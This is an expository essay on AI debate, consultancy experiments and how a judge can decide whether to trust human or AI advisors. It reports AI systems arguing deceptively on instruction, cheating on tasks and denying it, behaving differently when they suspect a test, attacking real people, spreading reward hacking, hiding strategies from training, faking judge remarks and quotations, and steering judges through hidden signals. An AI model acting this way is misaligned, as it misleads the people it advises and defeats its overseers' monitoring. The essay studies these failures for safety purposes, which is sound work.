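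Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and found that arguing for the truth helped an AI advisor mainly with people who were already confident. When a participant was 50 percent confident, arguing for the right answer instead of the wrong one raised the AI's chance of success by about 1 percentage point. At 90 percent confidence, the difference was about 17 points, mostly because people who were confident and correct were hard to mislead. A judge who consults an advisor because she doesn't know the answer gets little of this protection.

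The AI sometimes gave up the answer it was supposed to defend. It did so in 8 percent of the conversations in which it argued for a wrong answer, and in only one of the 1,467 in which it argued for a right one. A participant who saw such a concession could be almost certain that the abandoned answer was wrong. In 14 of the 119 cases, the AI corrected someone who already agreed with it. Nearly half of the concessions came from a single question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The AI had to argue that the starter would reach half its day-10 size on day 5, but it is easy to see by working backwards that the right answer is day 9.

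All these concessions came from GPT-4.5, the OpenAI model in the first three experiments. GPT-5 replaced it in the fourth and conceded in none of 702 conversations. Jones and colleagues had removed the questions that produced the most concessions before the fourth experiment, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6 percent of the conversations in which it argued for a wrong answer. They suspect that GPT-5 was better at following its instructions, which were to mislead people.

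## Whether human judges side with the honest party

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, each person faced one advisor at a time, with nobody to contradict it. Other teams have added a second advisor who argues the opposite and measured how often people reach the right answer. People usually do better with the second advisor, but how much better seems to depend on what they can check for themselves.

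These teams assigned sides to the debaters regardless of what they believed. Researchers often call the debater who argues for the right answer "honest", but that debater may lie, and at least one did. How often judges side with this debater is therefore only a proxy for how often they side with an advisor who says what he believes.

### When the judge sees verified quotations

Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long, which only the debaters had read. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. Software highlighted the quotations, so the judge knew they were word for word. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, twelve of them from New York University's debate team.

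Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. They did better in debates even though they saw less of the story, an average of 3.5 percent compared with 5.8 percent in consultancies. The team suggests that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent can't refute it, whereas a consultant has to support everything with quotations.

The difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant, whether or not the team allows for differences in skill between judges. The team also added the consultancies months after the debates began, and the group of participants had changed somewhat by then.

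Judges also scored worse in consultancies than in debates, averaging −1.24 versus −0.89 on the team's logarithmic score. A judge who ignored the consultant and stayed at 50 percent would have scored −1. A judge who was right 74 percent of the time and always said 74 percent would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty for extra rounds. The gap between −0.83 and −1.24 came from that penalty and from judges stating probabilities that didn't match how often they were right.

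In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used stories from the same collection but replaced the human debaters with language models. They began with 30 human judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their verdicts well. The table shows how often judges in the two projects were right.

| Advisors | Judges | No advisor | Single advisor | Debate |
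|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4 was a poor debater in 2023. It quoted less than half as much as the human debaters and often repeated quotations. It was also a poor liar. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it was the consultant for a wrong answer, but only 74 percent when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so its figures are mainly of historical interest.

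Khan and colleagues also tested whether asking questions helps judges. In some debates, the human judge could comment after each round, ask for clarification or question either debater. In others, she only read the finished transcript. Accuracy was the same in both formats, which surprised the team, since questions should let a judge steer the debate toward whatever she is unsure about.

Verified quotations made more difference, at least to an AI judge. The judge did worst when the debaters could only argue, better when they could argue and quote, and best when they could only quote. So the arguments they added to the quotations helped the wrong side on balance. If the same holds for people, the patient with the torn cartilage might decide better by reading the key sentences of each doctor's studies without either doctor's commentary.

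The software marked any quotation that didn't match the story as unverified, and Khan and colleagues told the judges to trust only verified quotations. AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway, so the team revised the instructions to reduce this.

### A lie, an admission and a helpful liar

Michael and colleagues published some of their transcripts, and a few show judges reacting to the signals of honesty described in earlier sections. These are individual cases, and the team picked several of them because they were interesting.

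In one story, a woman called Evelyn infiltrates the compound of Perat, an enemy who can read minds. The judge had to decide whether Perat trusted Evelyn because she had fooled him, which was the right answer, or read her true thoughts and manipulated her. The debater for the wrong answer said that Perat had made Evelyn shoot her own father. The debater for the right answer replied, apparently falsely, that another woman had fired the shot. The first debater pointed out that only Evelyn and Perat were on the balcony. The judge had at one point given the right answer a 75 percent chance, but ended 99 percent sure of the wrong one.

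The lie was probably unnecessary. Evelyn might have shot her father to keep up her disguise, so the debater could have admitted that she fired and still argued that Perat trusted her.

In another debate, the debater for the right answer misread the story and said that some stolen emeralds were on Jupiter, when they were on Mars. His opponent called this a lie. He replied that his opponent was correct, that he had read too quickly, and that the mistake didn't affect the question. When the judge asked him to explain the lie, he admitted the mistake again. The judge then wrote that this was his second "flat-out lie" and that this alone was reason enough to vote against him. The judge put the wrong answer at 90 percent, although the opponent had admitted that he had no direct evidence for the ransom plot in that answer.

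Judges usually turned strongly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, though the team hadn't told them to punish lies. This is sensible, since a debater defending a wrong answer has more need to say false things. But here it counted against a debater who had made an honest misreading, and admitting the mistake didn't save the debater. In the witness studies, people forgave errors more readily when the witness had sounded unsure from the start, but this debater had not sounded unsure.

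Dishonest consultants could be very cooperative. One question asked why a Russian spy in a story sold weapons to two Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted scapegoats, but the consultant had to argue that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. When the judge asked what evidence a debater might use for the scapegoat answer, the consultant readily mentioned that the police had arrested the Cubans with weapons, and added that this answer would be a tough sell. The judge's confidence in the wrong answer rose from 50 to 70 percent. Later, the consultant said he was a little lost, asked the judge to rephrase a question, and tried to help in the meantime.

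The consultant never mentioned that the spy had left an invoice belonging to the Cubans in a stolen car to frame them. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60 percent confidence. When other participants debated the same question, the debater for the right answer quoted the passage about the invoice, and their judge ended 99 percent sure of the right answer. The consultant had asked for clarification and volunteered evidence against his own answer, but neither hurt his case because he chose which evidence to volunteer.

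The participants noticed this pattern. In feedback sessions, they advised dishonest consultants to appear compliant, especially with a suspicious judge, and judges not to believe someone just because he engages with them.

Another judge asked for specific passages and caught a consultant withholding evidence. He had answered that the main benefit of becoming a changeling was superhuman powers. Each quotation showed its position in the story, so she could ask for everything between two points. When she did, he supplied the surrounding words but left out "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling", which counted against his answer. Her confidence in the answer fell from 65 to 40 percent when she saw the gap, and to 10 percent after she insisted on the full passage and he supplied it. As disclosure theory predicts, the judge held the omission against him because she knew that he had the words.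 The exchange took many rounds, and the team says that such success was unusual in consultancies.

Most of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' debates had more to do with missing evidence and haste than with misreading who seemed sincere. The researchers reviewed the roughly two dozen debates in which judges were wrong and found that the debater for the right answer had failed to use important evidence in 46 percent of them. In a third, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing her mind, before anyone could answer her reasoning. She had relied on superficial features of the debaters' behaviour in only about one in eight.

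### Debates without verified quotations

Carro and colleagues studied debates in which the judges, like the patient whose doctors disagree, had no quotations that software had checked against a source text. They chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules). For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair for three turns of at most 100 words.

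Each participant first chose the statement that seemed more likely, then read the debate and chose again. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. The experiment had five versions and 507 participants in total. In the main version, accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. Among people who instead questioned a single AI consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

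The gain is statistically significant, but it probably overstates how much debates help. The people who read debates happened to start 10 points lower in accuracy than those who talked to a consultant. If some of them were guessing both times, their accuracy would have moved toward 50 percent without the debaters' help. Two other groups read debates before discussing them with others. These groups started near 50 percent and gained 11 and 4 points. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

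Even after the debates, these three groups were right only 54 to 63 percent of the time, compared with 84 and 88 percent in the experiments with verified quotations. The questions, debaters and judges also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the quotations. But Khan and colleagues expected such a gap, because without verified evidence a debater can invent a story in which his answer is correct. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them, so a few verdicts counted as wrong may have been right.

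Some participants read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. For example, they read about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic airliners or had only concerned exploratory research, then said whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The second question should be easier for someone who had learned from the debate that these airliners existed. After the debate, 58.4 percent were right, but the margin of error runs from 49 to 67 percent, so the result could be due to chance.

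Carro and colleagues take the similarity between 57.6 and 58.4 percent as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But both figures are close to what guessing would produce, so they could be similar because people learned little from either kind of debate.

### Adding up several judges

Combining the judgements of several people helped more. If three judges vote independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

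$$p^2(3 - 2p).$$

When $p$ is 57.6 percent, this comes to about 61 percent. Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had read debates. Simple voting raised the groups' accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. *Weighted voting*, which gives more weight to the votes of more confident people, raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best result for any of their methods. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before it and 62.2 percent after.

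Confident judges were right more often, which is necessary for weighted voting to help. Among people who were at least 75 percent confident after a debate, 74 percent were right, compared with 61 percent overall. In Khan and colleagues' debates without judge questions, human judges who were at least 75 percent confident were right 94 percent of the time. Confidence was less reliable at the top of the scale in the 2023 debates, where judges who were at least 95 percent confident were right 88 percent of the time.

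Voting lowers accuracy when most judges are wrong. If each of the three judges is right only 41.3 percent of the time, as people were before the debates in the main version, the majority is right about 37 percent of the time. A liar who can mislead the typical judge therefore benefits from a larger panel, unless its members have different weaknesses.

AI judges gave mixed results on the same questions. After debates, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent for GPT-5.2. It fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, though this could be chance, and from 72.3 to 47.5 percent for Gemma-3-4B, a small model. The better AI judges could probably answer many of the questions from their training, so debates had little room to raise their accuracy and could lower it. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the judges hadn't read the story and started near 50 percent, so even a moderately helpful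 debate could improve their accuracy.

In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed sides during discussion more often when they were right (16.5 percent of cases) than when they were wrong (8.6 percent). The pattern reversed in panels of different models with different assigned backgrounds, where minority judges changed sides in 11.1 percent of cases when they were right and 27.8 percent when they were wrong. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the backgrounds at the same time, so they can't say which mattered.

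### Rhetoric that works for either side

In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, rhetorical tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points toward whichever side used them. Switching the tricks from one side to the other therefore makes a difference of about 17 points, roughly as much as people gained from reading a debate in the main version of Carro and colleagues' experiment. This suggests that tricks help a liar more than we would expect if debates help judges because false claims are easier to attack.

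Liu and colleagues tested four devices separately:

| Device | Shift toward the side using it | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (fixing the judge's attention on an early claim) | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Logical fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

All four shifts favour the side that used the device, but none is statistically significant on its own, because only some participants saw each device. The experiment therefore doesn't show which device a judge should watch for. Since the team kept only rewrites that had swayed an AI judge, ordinary jargon may sway judges much less.

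Only 30 percent of participants could say afterwards which side had used a trick. They had chosen that side 48 percent of the time, while the other participants had chosen it 63 percent of the time. Recognising the trick may have protected them, but they were asked about it after giving their verdict, and people who had already voted against a debater may have been quicker to accuse him of trickery.

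Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the debater who accused the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when he spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference. There were only four stories, and this debater always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The first two may simply have been easier to solve.

The two figures average out at little better than guessing. The team deliberately made the task hard by choosing as the innocent suspect the one readers of each story had most often thought guilty. The debaters were told not to invent facts, so the judges' difficulty came from what the debaters emphasised and how they interpreted it. Checking quotations would have caught few of these tricks, because a selective argument can consist entirely of accurate quotations.

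Many participants explained their verdicts, and those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. Nobody had told them to focus on it, so the difference may arise because better detectives naturally look at physical evidence first. Researchers could easily test whether telling judges to do the same helps.

### Persuasive debaters and sincere ones

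Khan and colleagues found a more encouraging effect of persuasiveness. As their AI debaters became more persuasive, an AI judge grew more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. They made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. That model had not seen the story, so it couldn't favour true arguments by checking them against it.

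Researchers rated debaters the way chess federations rate players. Models won more often when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive models. In debates between two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, AI judges were right 76 percent of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of about 200 chess rating points for the debater with the right answer.

The findings of Khan and Liu may be compatible. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, and weaker ones were more likely to make quotations up. Debaters persuaded the judge partly by finding good passages, and the story contains better passages for the right answer. The team also limited the length of arguments, because its AI judge preferred longer ones. Liu and colleagues kept the facts the same and changed mainly how one side presented them, which can help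 either side. Persuasiveness is therefore more likely to favour the truth when debaters gain more from showing evidence than from style.

None of this shows whether a debater argues better when it believes what it says. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the Carro group, addresses this question using moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. The team asked four language models 300 questions, five times each, then asked again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same after the rewording, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. This is a minimal definition of belief, but it separates the answer a model normally gives from the one it is assigned to defend.

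The models then debated one another before an AI judge, and they won more often when they defended the answer they normally gave. This gives some support to the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth where nobody can say which answer is correct. But when another model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it gave higher ratings to those that went against the debater's belief, especially for clarity and relevance. A judge who takes a clear, well-organised argument as a sign of sincerity may therefore be mistaken.

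Before letting models choose which side to defend, the team described a judge to them whose outlook conflicted with their usual answer. The models tended to choose the side that would appeal to the judge, although they argued for it less persuasively. The patient has a similar problem if her surgeon can tell that she fears or wants an operation, because advice that matches her hopes may reflect what he has noticed about her.

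All the judges in that 2025 experiment were AI systems, so it doesn't show that people respond to sincerity. People may not react as an AI judge does. The AI judge favoured whoever spoke last when the debaters took turns, while the people in Liu and colleagues' experiment seemed to favour whoever spoke first.

### Signals that these experiments did not vary

None of these five projects varied whether the debater for the right answer asked for a pause, clarified the rules or conceded a point. The published transcripts contain concessions and clarifications, but the debaters chose when to make them, so nobody can tell how the same debate would have ended without them.

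Some of the experiments deliberately discouraged concessions. Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters and consultants often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer. They reduced this by picking wrong answers that were easier to defend and by rewording the instructions. Michael and colleagues let GPT-4 concede minor claims but not its answer. Both choices make sense for testing a determined liar, but they remove concessions that could have shown the judge which side was wrong.

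In a simple experiment, researchers could tell half of the debaters arguing for the right answer to concede one minor point, then compare the verdicts. This would measure whether conceding makes a debater more credible, but not how often liars would concede if they were free to choose.

To find out, researchers would have to reward debaters on both sides for winning, let them learn over many debates what works, and count how often each side concedes. The same design would work for pauses and requests to clarify the rules, if the judge has limited time and a pause uses some of it. Researchers could also run it with and without verified quotations, since a liar loses less by conceding a false claim when nobody could have exposed it.

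Even the simple version would need more than 500 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 8.6 points, the size that Liu and colleagues found for rhetoric. This assumes that each person judges one debate and that accuracy is near 50 percent. Carro and colleagues had 507 people in all five versions of their experiment combined.

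## What a judge can trust: the advisor, the claim or the procedure

Alex trusted the wrong advisor but won his chess game because he judged the moves himself. The patient with the torn cartilage can judge only a few of the claims she hears. For the rest, she has to rely on the person making the claim or on the rules under which he makes it.

To rely on a claim, she needs to be able to check it in the time she has. If she looks up the trial the second doctor described and finds he described it correctly, his motives no longer matter for that claim. To rely on an advisor, she needs an estimate of how likely his advice on this particular question is to be sound. To rely on a procedure, such as a debate with set rules, she needs a reason to think that liars usually lose under those rules and that everybody followed them.

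### When to follow advice she can't check

Let $p$ be the probability that the advice is sound. Let $G$ be what the judge gains by following sound advice and $L$ what she loses by following unsound advice, both compared with ignoring it. On average, she does better by following the advice if

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

Suppose the patient asks an AI advisor about her knee and thinks its advice is 90 percent likely to be sound. It recommends a $40 brace. If the advice is sound, the brace is worth $100 more to her than it costs. Otherwise, she wastes the $40. The advisor also tells her to cancel her operation. If that advice is sound, she saves $5,000 in fees and lost work. If it isn't, she suffers lasting damage she would have paid $100,000 to avoid.

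| Advice | Average gain | Average loss | Trust she needs | Most she should pay for a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the brace | $90 | $4 | 29% | $4 |
| Cancel the operation | $4,500 | $10,000 | 95% | $4,500 |

She should buy the brace but not cancel the operation, although she trusts the advisor equally on both. The last column shows which claim is more worth checking. A perfect check on the brace would save her only $4 on average. A perfect check on the operation would let her cancel in the 90 percent of cases when cancelling is right, so even a fairly expensive second opinion may be worthwhile.

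The rule needs the probability for this question, which can differ greatly from the advisor's overall record. A doctor who lies only about implants may be right 95 percent of the time, but a patient who uses that figure when he recommends an implant will follow advice she should reject. A liar may also save his lies for decisions on which he has the most to gain, so a judge should expect $p$ to be lower when the stakes are high, unless she has a reason to think otherwise.

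### Where the first estimate comes from

A judge can use Bayes' rule to revise her estimate of an advisor, but she needs an estimate to start from. For a surgeon, she can base it on his licence, his hospital and who pays him. For an AI advisor, she can use tests that other people have run, because everyone who consults the same model is consulting copies of one advisor. She would learn much less about one surgeon from a test of another. Without such information, people seem to start with a high estimate, as they did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

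In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. It includes the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

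OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The spread among Google's models suggests that a judge should look up the exact model she is using rather than rely on the company's name.

She can't put these rates straight into the decision rule, because cheating on a task differs from misleading the person who asked for advice, and the rates don't cover honest mistakes. They may still be evidence about honesty, since Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which learning to cheat during training could lead a model to misbehave more broadly. But an average rate doesn't show how a model's cheating is spread across scenarios. A model with a rate of 8 percent might cheat occasionally in every scenario, or it might cheat every time in two of the 25 and never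 in the others. In the second case, she could use it safely if she knew which two to avoid.

In a July 2026 test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. So a judge may learn little from an AI advisor's denial that it cheated. Cheating can also lead her to overestimate the advisor's reliability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model can seem to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited a weakness in the test.

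### Why a good test result may not carry over

An AI advisor often suspects it is being tested, so it may behave differently with a judge than it did in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

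Anthropic looked for the same suspicion in its own audits, using tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses these results and objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the change was for the better or worse.

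A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1 percent of cases, and the model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects one in 43 percent of cases, its rate of misbehaviour in the remaining cases is

$$\frac{1\%}{0.57} \approx 1.8\%.$$

If the model suspects a test in 96 percent of cases, the same audit result implies a rate of 25 percent in the other 4 percent. A judge whose requests look real to the model would face the 25 percent rate. This is an extreme case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it.

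Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

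A judge should usually give more weight to a bad test result than to a good one. Honest and dishonest models both have reason to behave well when they think somebody is testing them, so good behaviour is weak evidence of honesty.

Tests of a model on its own may also be weak evidence of how it behaves with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it. Having an AI reviewer reject the teammate's cheat gave only limited protection, since 34 percent of agents still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem, at a rate of 70 percent, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen no earlier work. A judge whose AI advisor works with other agents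 therefore needs a test of the whole team.

### Assuming that one debater is honest

A judge who knows little about her advisors might prefer to rely on the rules of a debate. Barnes and colleagues instructed judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. Under that assumption, a judge can accept any claim that both debaters accept, and she can rule against a debater if she finds compelling evidence that he has lied. Barnes and colleagues thought that detecting a lie could be much easier than weighing everything each side had said.

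Agreement is informative because an honest debater who knows the subject would object to a false claim. How informative it is depends on who the debaters are. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, debaters always accept true claims, and an honest but imperfect debater misses one false claim in five.

| Debaters who both accept the claim | Chance that they accept it if it is false | Chance that it is true |
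|---|---|---|
| At least one who is honest and never mistaken | 0% | 100% |
| Two honest ones who make unrelated mistakes | 4% | 96% |
| Two honest ones who make the same mistakes | 20% | 83% |
| Two liars who both want her to believe it | 100% | 50% |

When both debaters make the same mistakes, the judge learns nothing from the second that she didn't learn from the first. AI debaters are often copies of one model, as they were in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Copies suit cross-examination and prover-estimator debate, which work best when each side knows what the other knows. But copies are also likely to share blind spots, so the judge should give their agreement less weight than she would give agreement between two unrelated experts.

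Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that both debaters might lie, but argued that how the judge rules in that case doesn't matter as long as an honest debater would beat any liar more than half the time. Suppose an honest debater would win 60 percent of debates against any liar. When two liars debate, only one can win, so at least one of them wins no more than half the time. That liar would do better by becoming honest and winning 60 percent, so training should never settle on a pair of liars.

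The argument is about where training ends up if all goes well. Barnes and colleagues had not fully worked out how the instruction would affect training before that point. Early on, both debaters may say many false things. A judge who accepts whatever they agree on will then reward falsehoods, and when she catches one in a lie, she learns little about whether the other has the right answer.

The argument also doesn't help someone who meets her advisors only once. A developer can reasonably tell judges to assume that one debater is honest, in order to shape the debaters' incentives. The patient can't influence her doctors' incentives that way, and if both take money from the same implant maker, assuming that one is honest would lead her to believe whatever they agree on.

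### A safety argument built on debate

A *safety case* sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. One copy of the system answers the developers' questions but can't run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, then sends back a research paper, after which the datacentre is reset.

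Their argument has four parts:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small in use, because the developers keep debating the system's answers and retraining it on the results.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so a sincerely mistaken system would count as dishonest. This suits their purpose because a false research result can do damage regardless of intent.

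To support the first part, they need to rule out *exploration hacking*, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For instance, a debater might hide a strong counterargument from people by never using it. The debates would then look normal, and training would seem finished. Buhl and colleagues had some ideas for detecting this but no reliable method.

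The second part depends on the debate rules and the human judges. The rules must prevent a debater from winning with an obfuscated argument, and Buhl and colleagues planned to use prover-estimator debate for this. They pointed out that, unlike cross-examination, it doesn't stop a debater from using a word in different senses in different sub-claims, and they hoped that later rules would combine the two. Judges' random mistakes should cancel out over a long training run, but a bias that always favours the same kind of false claim would not.

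The same distinction matters when the system produces a finished paper. The developers put the paper through several debates and use it only if it passes all of them. If a false paper has an even chance of passing each debate and the results are independent, only one in 1,024 passes ten debates. But a false paper that exploits a bias shared by all the judges may pass all ten.

The fourth part returns to the decision rule. Buhl and colleagues call a use low-stakes if the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. A company that loses at most $200 per bad answer and retrains the system every 500 answers can lose at most $100,000 before retraining, which may be acceptable if the company is large. The patient is making a single decision about her knee, and retraining the advisor afterwards wouldn't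 undo any harm from it.

They also don't assume that the errors are harmless accidents. If a system gives 10,000 answers and 1 percent are wrong, a hostile system could choose which 100 to get wrong so that their effects combine. They therefore treat each error as the worst one possible and rely on the offline datacentre and the regular resets to limit the harm, in effect keeping $L$ small because they can't be sure enough of $p$.

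In 2025, Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument along these lines. Their sketch is useful to a judge mainly as a list of what she would have to believe before relying on a debate between AI systems. She would need evidence about how the developers trained the debaters, which she can't get by listening to the debate.

### How training can spoil a signal

Training can teach an advisor to produce the signs that a judge looks for. When Kenton and colleagues trained their model without a critic, it began adding comments to its solutions written as if by the AI judge or a critic. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. In runs with a deliberately weakened AI judge, it wrote remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Meanwhile, the standard AI judge's written verdicts shrank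 from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

When training included a critic, the model no longer used these tricks in the later stages, although it still took mathematical shortcuts. The critic often conceded early in training that a solution was right, but it rarely did so later, because it earned its reward by convincing the AI judge that the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues had told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to present the strongest case against every solution, but both kinds ended up making the same petty objections.

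The critic's failure to concede therefore meant less as training went on. When the AI judge was weakened, the critic also made up quotations from the solution it was attacking. The judge was easily swayed, though software like that of Michael and colleagues could have flagged the false quotations.

Training rewards also overrode bad instructions. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the model to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, and sometimes revealed this with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end of training it was solving the problems correctly, probably because that was an easier way to win. This suggests a judge would learn more from knowing what an AI advisor's training rewarded than from reading its instructions. However, these instructions were a mild test, and a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be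 harder to correct.

A penalty can also make a signal less reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of cheating. Suppose a model takes a shortcut on 40 tasks out of 100 and mentions it in its reasoning on 30 of them. When the reasoning includes no mention of a shortcut, there is a 14 percent chance (10 in 70) that the model took one anyway. Its developer then penalises it for every shortcut it mentions. If it still takes 40 shortcuts but now mentions only 10, the chance rises to 33 percent (30 in 90).

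The penalty discourages the model from mentioning a shortcut, so its silence becomes weaker evidence that it didn't take one. Human judges can discourage human advisors from admitting mistakes in the same way. In one of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge punished a debater for admitting an honest misreading. If judges regularly did this, debaters would learn not to admit their mistakes.

### True statements that still steer the judge

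Suppose the procedure works, so that the judge reaches the right verdict and the advisors say nothing false. Holland and colleagues point out that an advisor can still have a second aim. They describe its overall goal as

$$U = \Phi + \lambda\Psi,$$

where $\Phi$ measures how well the advisor does its official task, such as winning the debate, and $\Psi$ measures how far it achieves the second aim. The number $\lambda$ shows how much it cares about the second aim. If many different arguments would win, it can choose the winning argument that serves the second aim best, at no cost to its official task.

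In this kind of debate, the judge can only estimate the right probabilities from samples, so she has to allow small errors in the ones a debater reports. The size of the error she allows depends on how sensitive the final answer is to errors along the way. If the constant that measures this sensitivity is 1, a reported probability can be off by up to about 0.17 percentage points.

Coin tosses show what a debater could do with so small an allowance. Suppose it makes a fair coin land heads 50.1 percent of the time to send one message and 49.9 percent to send another. Nobody could notice this tilt in a hundred tosses. But 250,000 tosses would produce about 125,250 heads in the first case and 124,750 in the second, and an observer who knew what to look for could identify the message about 84 percent of the time. In Holland and colleagues' analysis, the information conveyed grows with the square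 of the tilt, so doubling the tilt conveys about four times as much, until the whole message has been revealed.

This result concerns how much a transcript reveals about a hidden fact, not whether anyone changes their mind. Liu and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence about people, because rewritten speeches shifted verdicts even though the facts of each story stayed the same. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their safety case, where a debate about whether a research paper contains untrue claims may not catch one that is accurate but subtly misleading.

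An opponent who looks for false statements one at a time will find nothing to object to. Holland and colleagues therefore also let the opponent look for small errors that lean the same way over many rounds. This leaves less room for persistent bias, but it gives the judge more to check and covers only the kind of steering they studied.

The patient could try something similar with the second doctor's true stories about surgical mishaps. If she writes down where each one happened, she may notice that they all come from the hospital that competes with his clinic. She can then ask him about cases from his own clinic and about any patients he knows of who did well after surgery. She can still accept his advice about her knee if other evidence supports it, without adopting his opinion of the other hospital.
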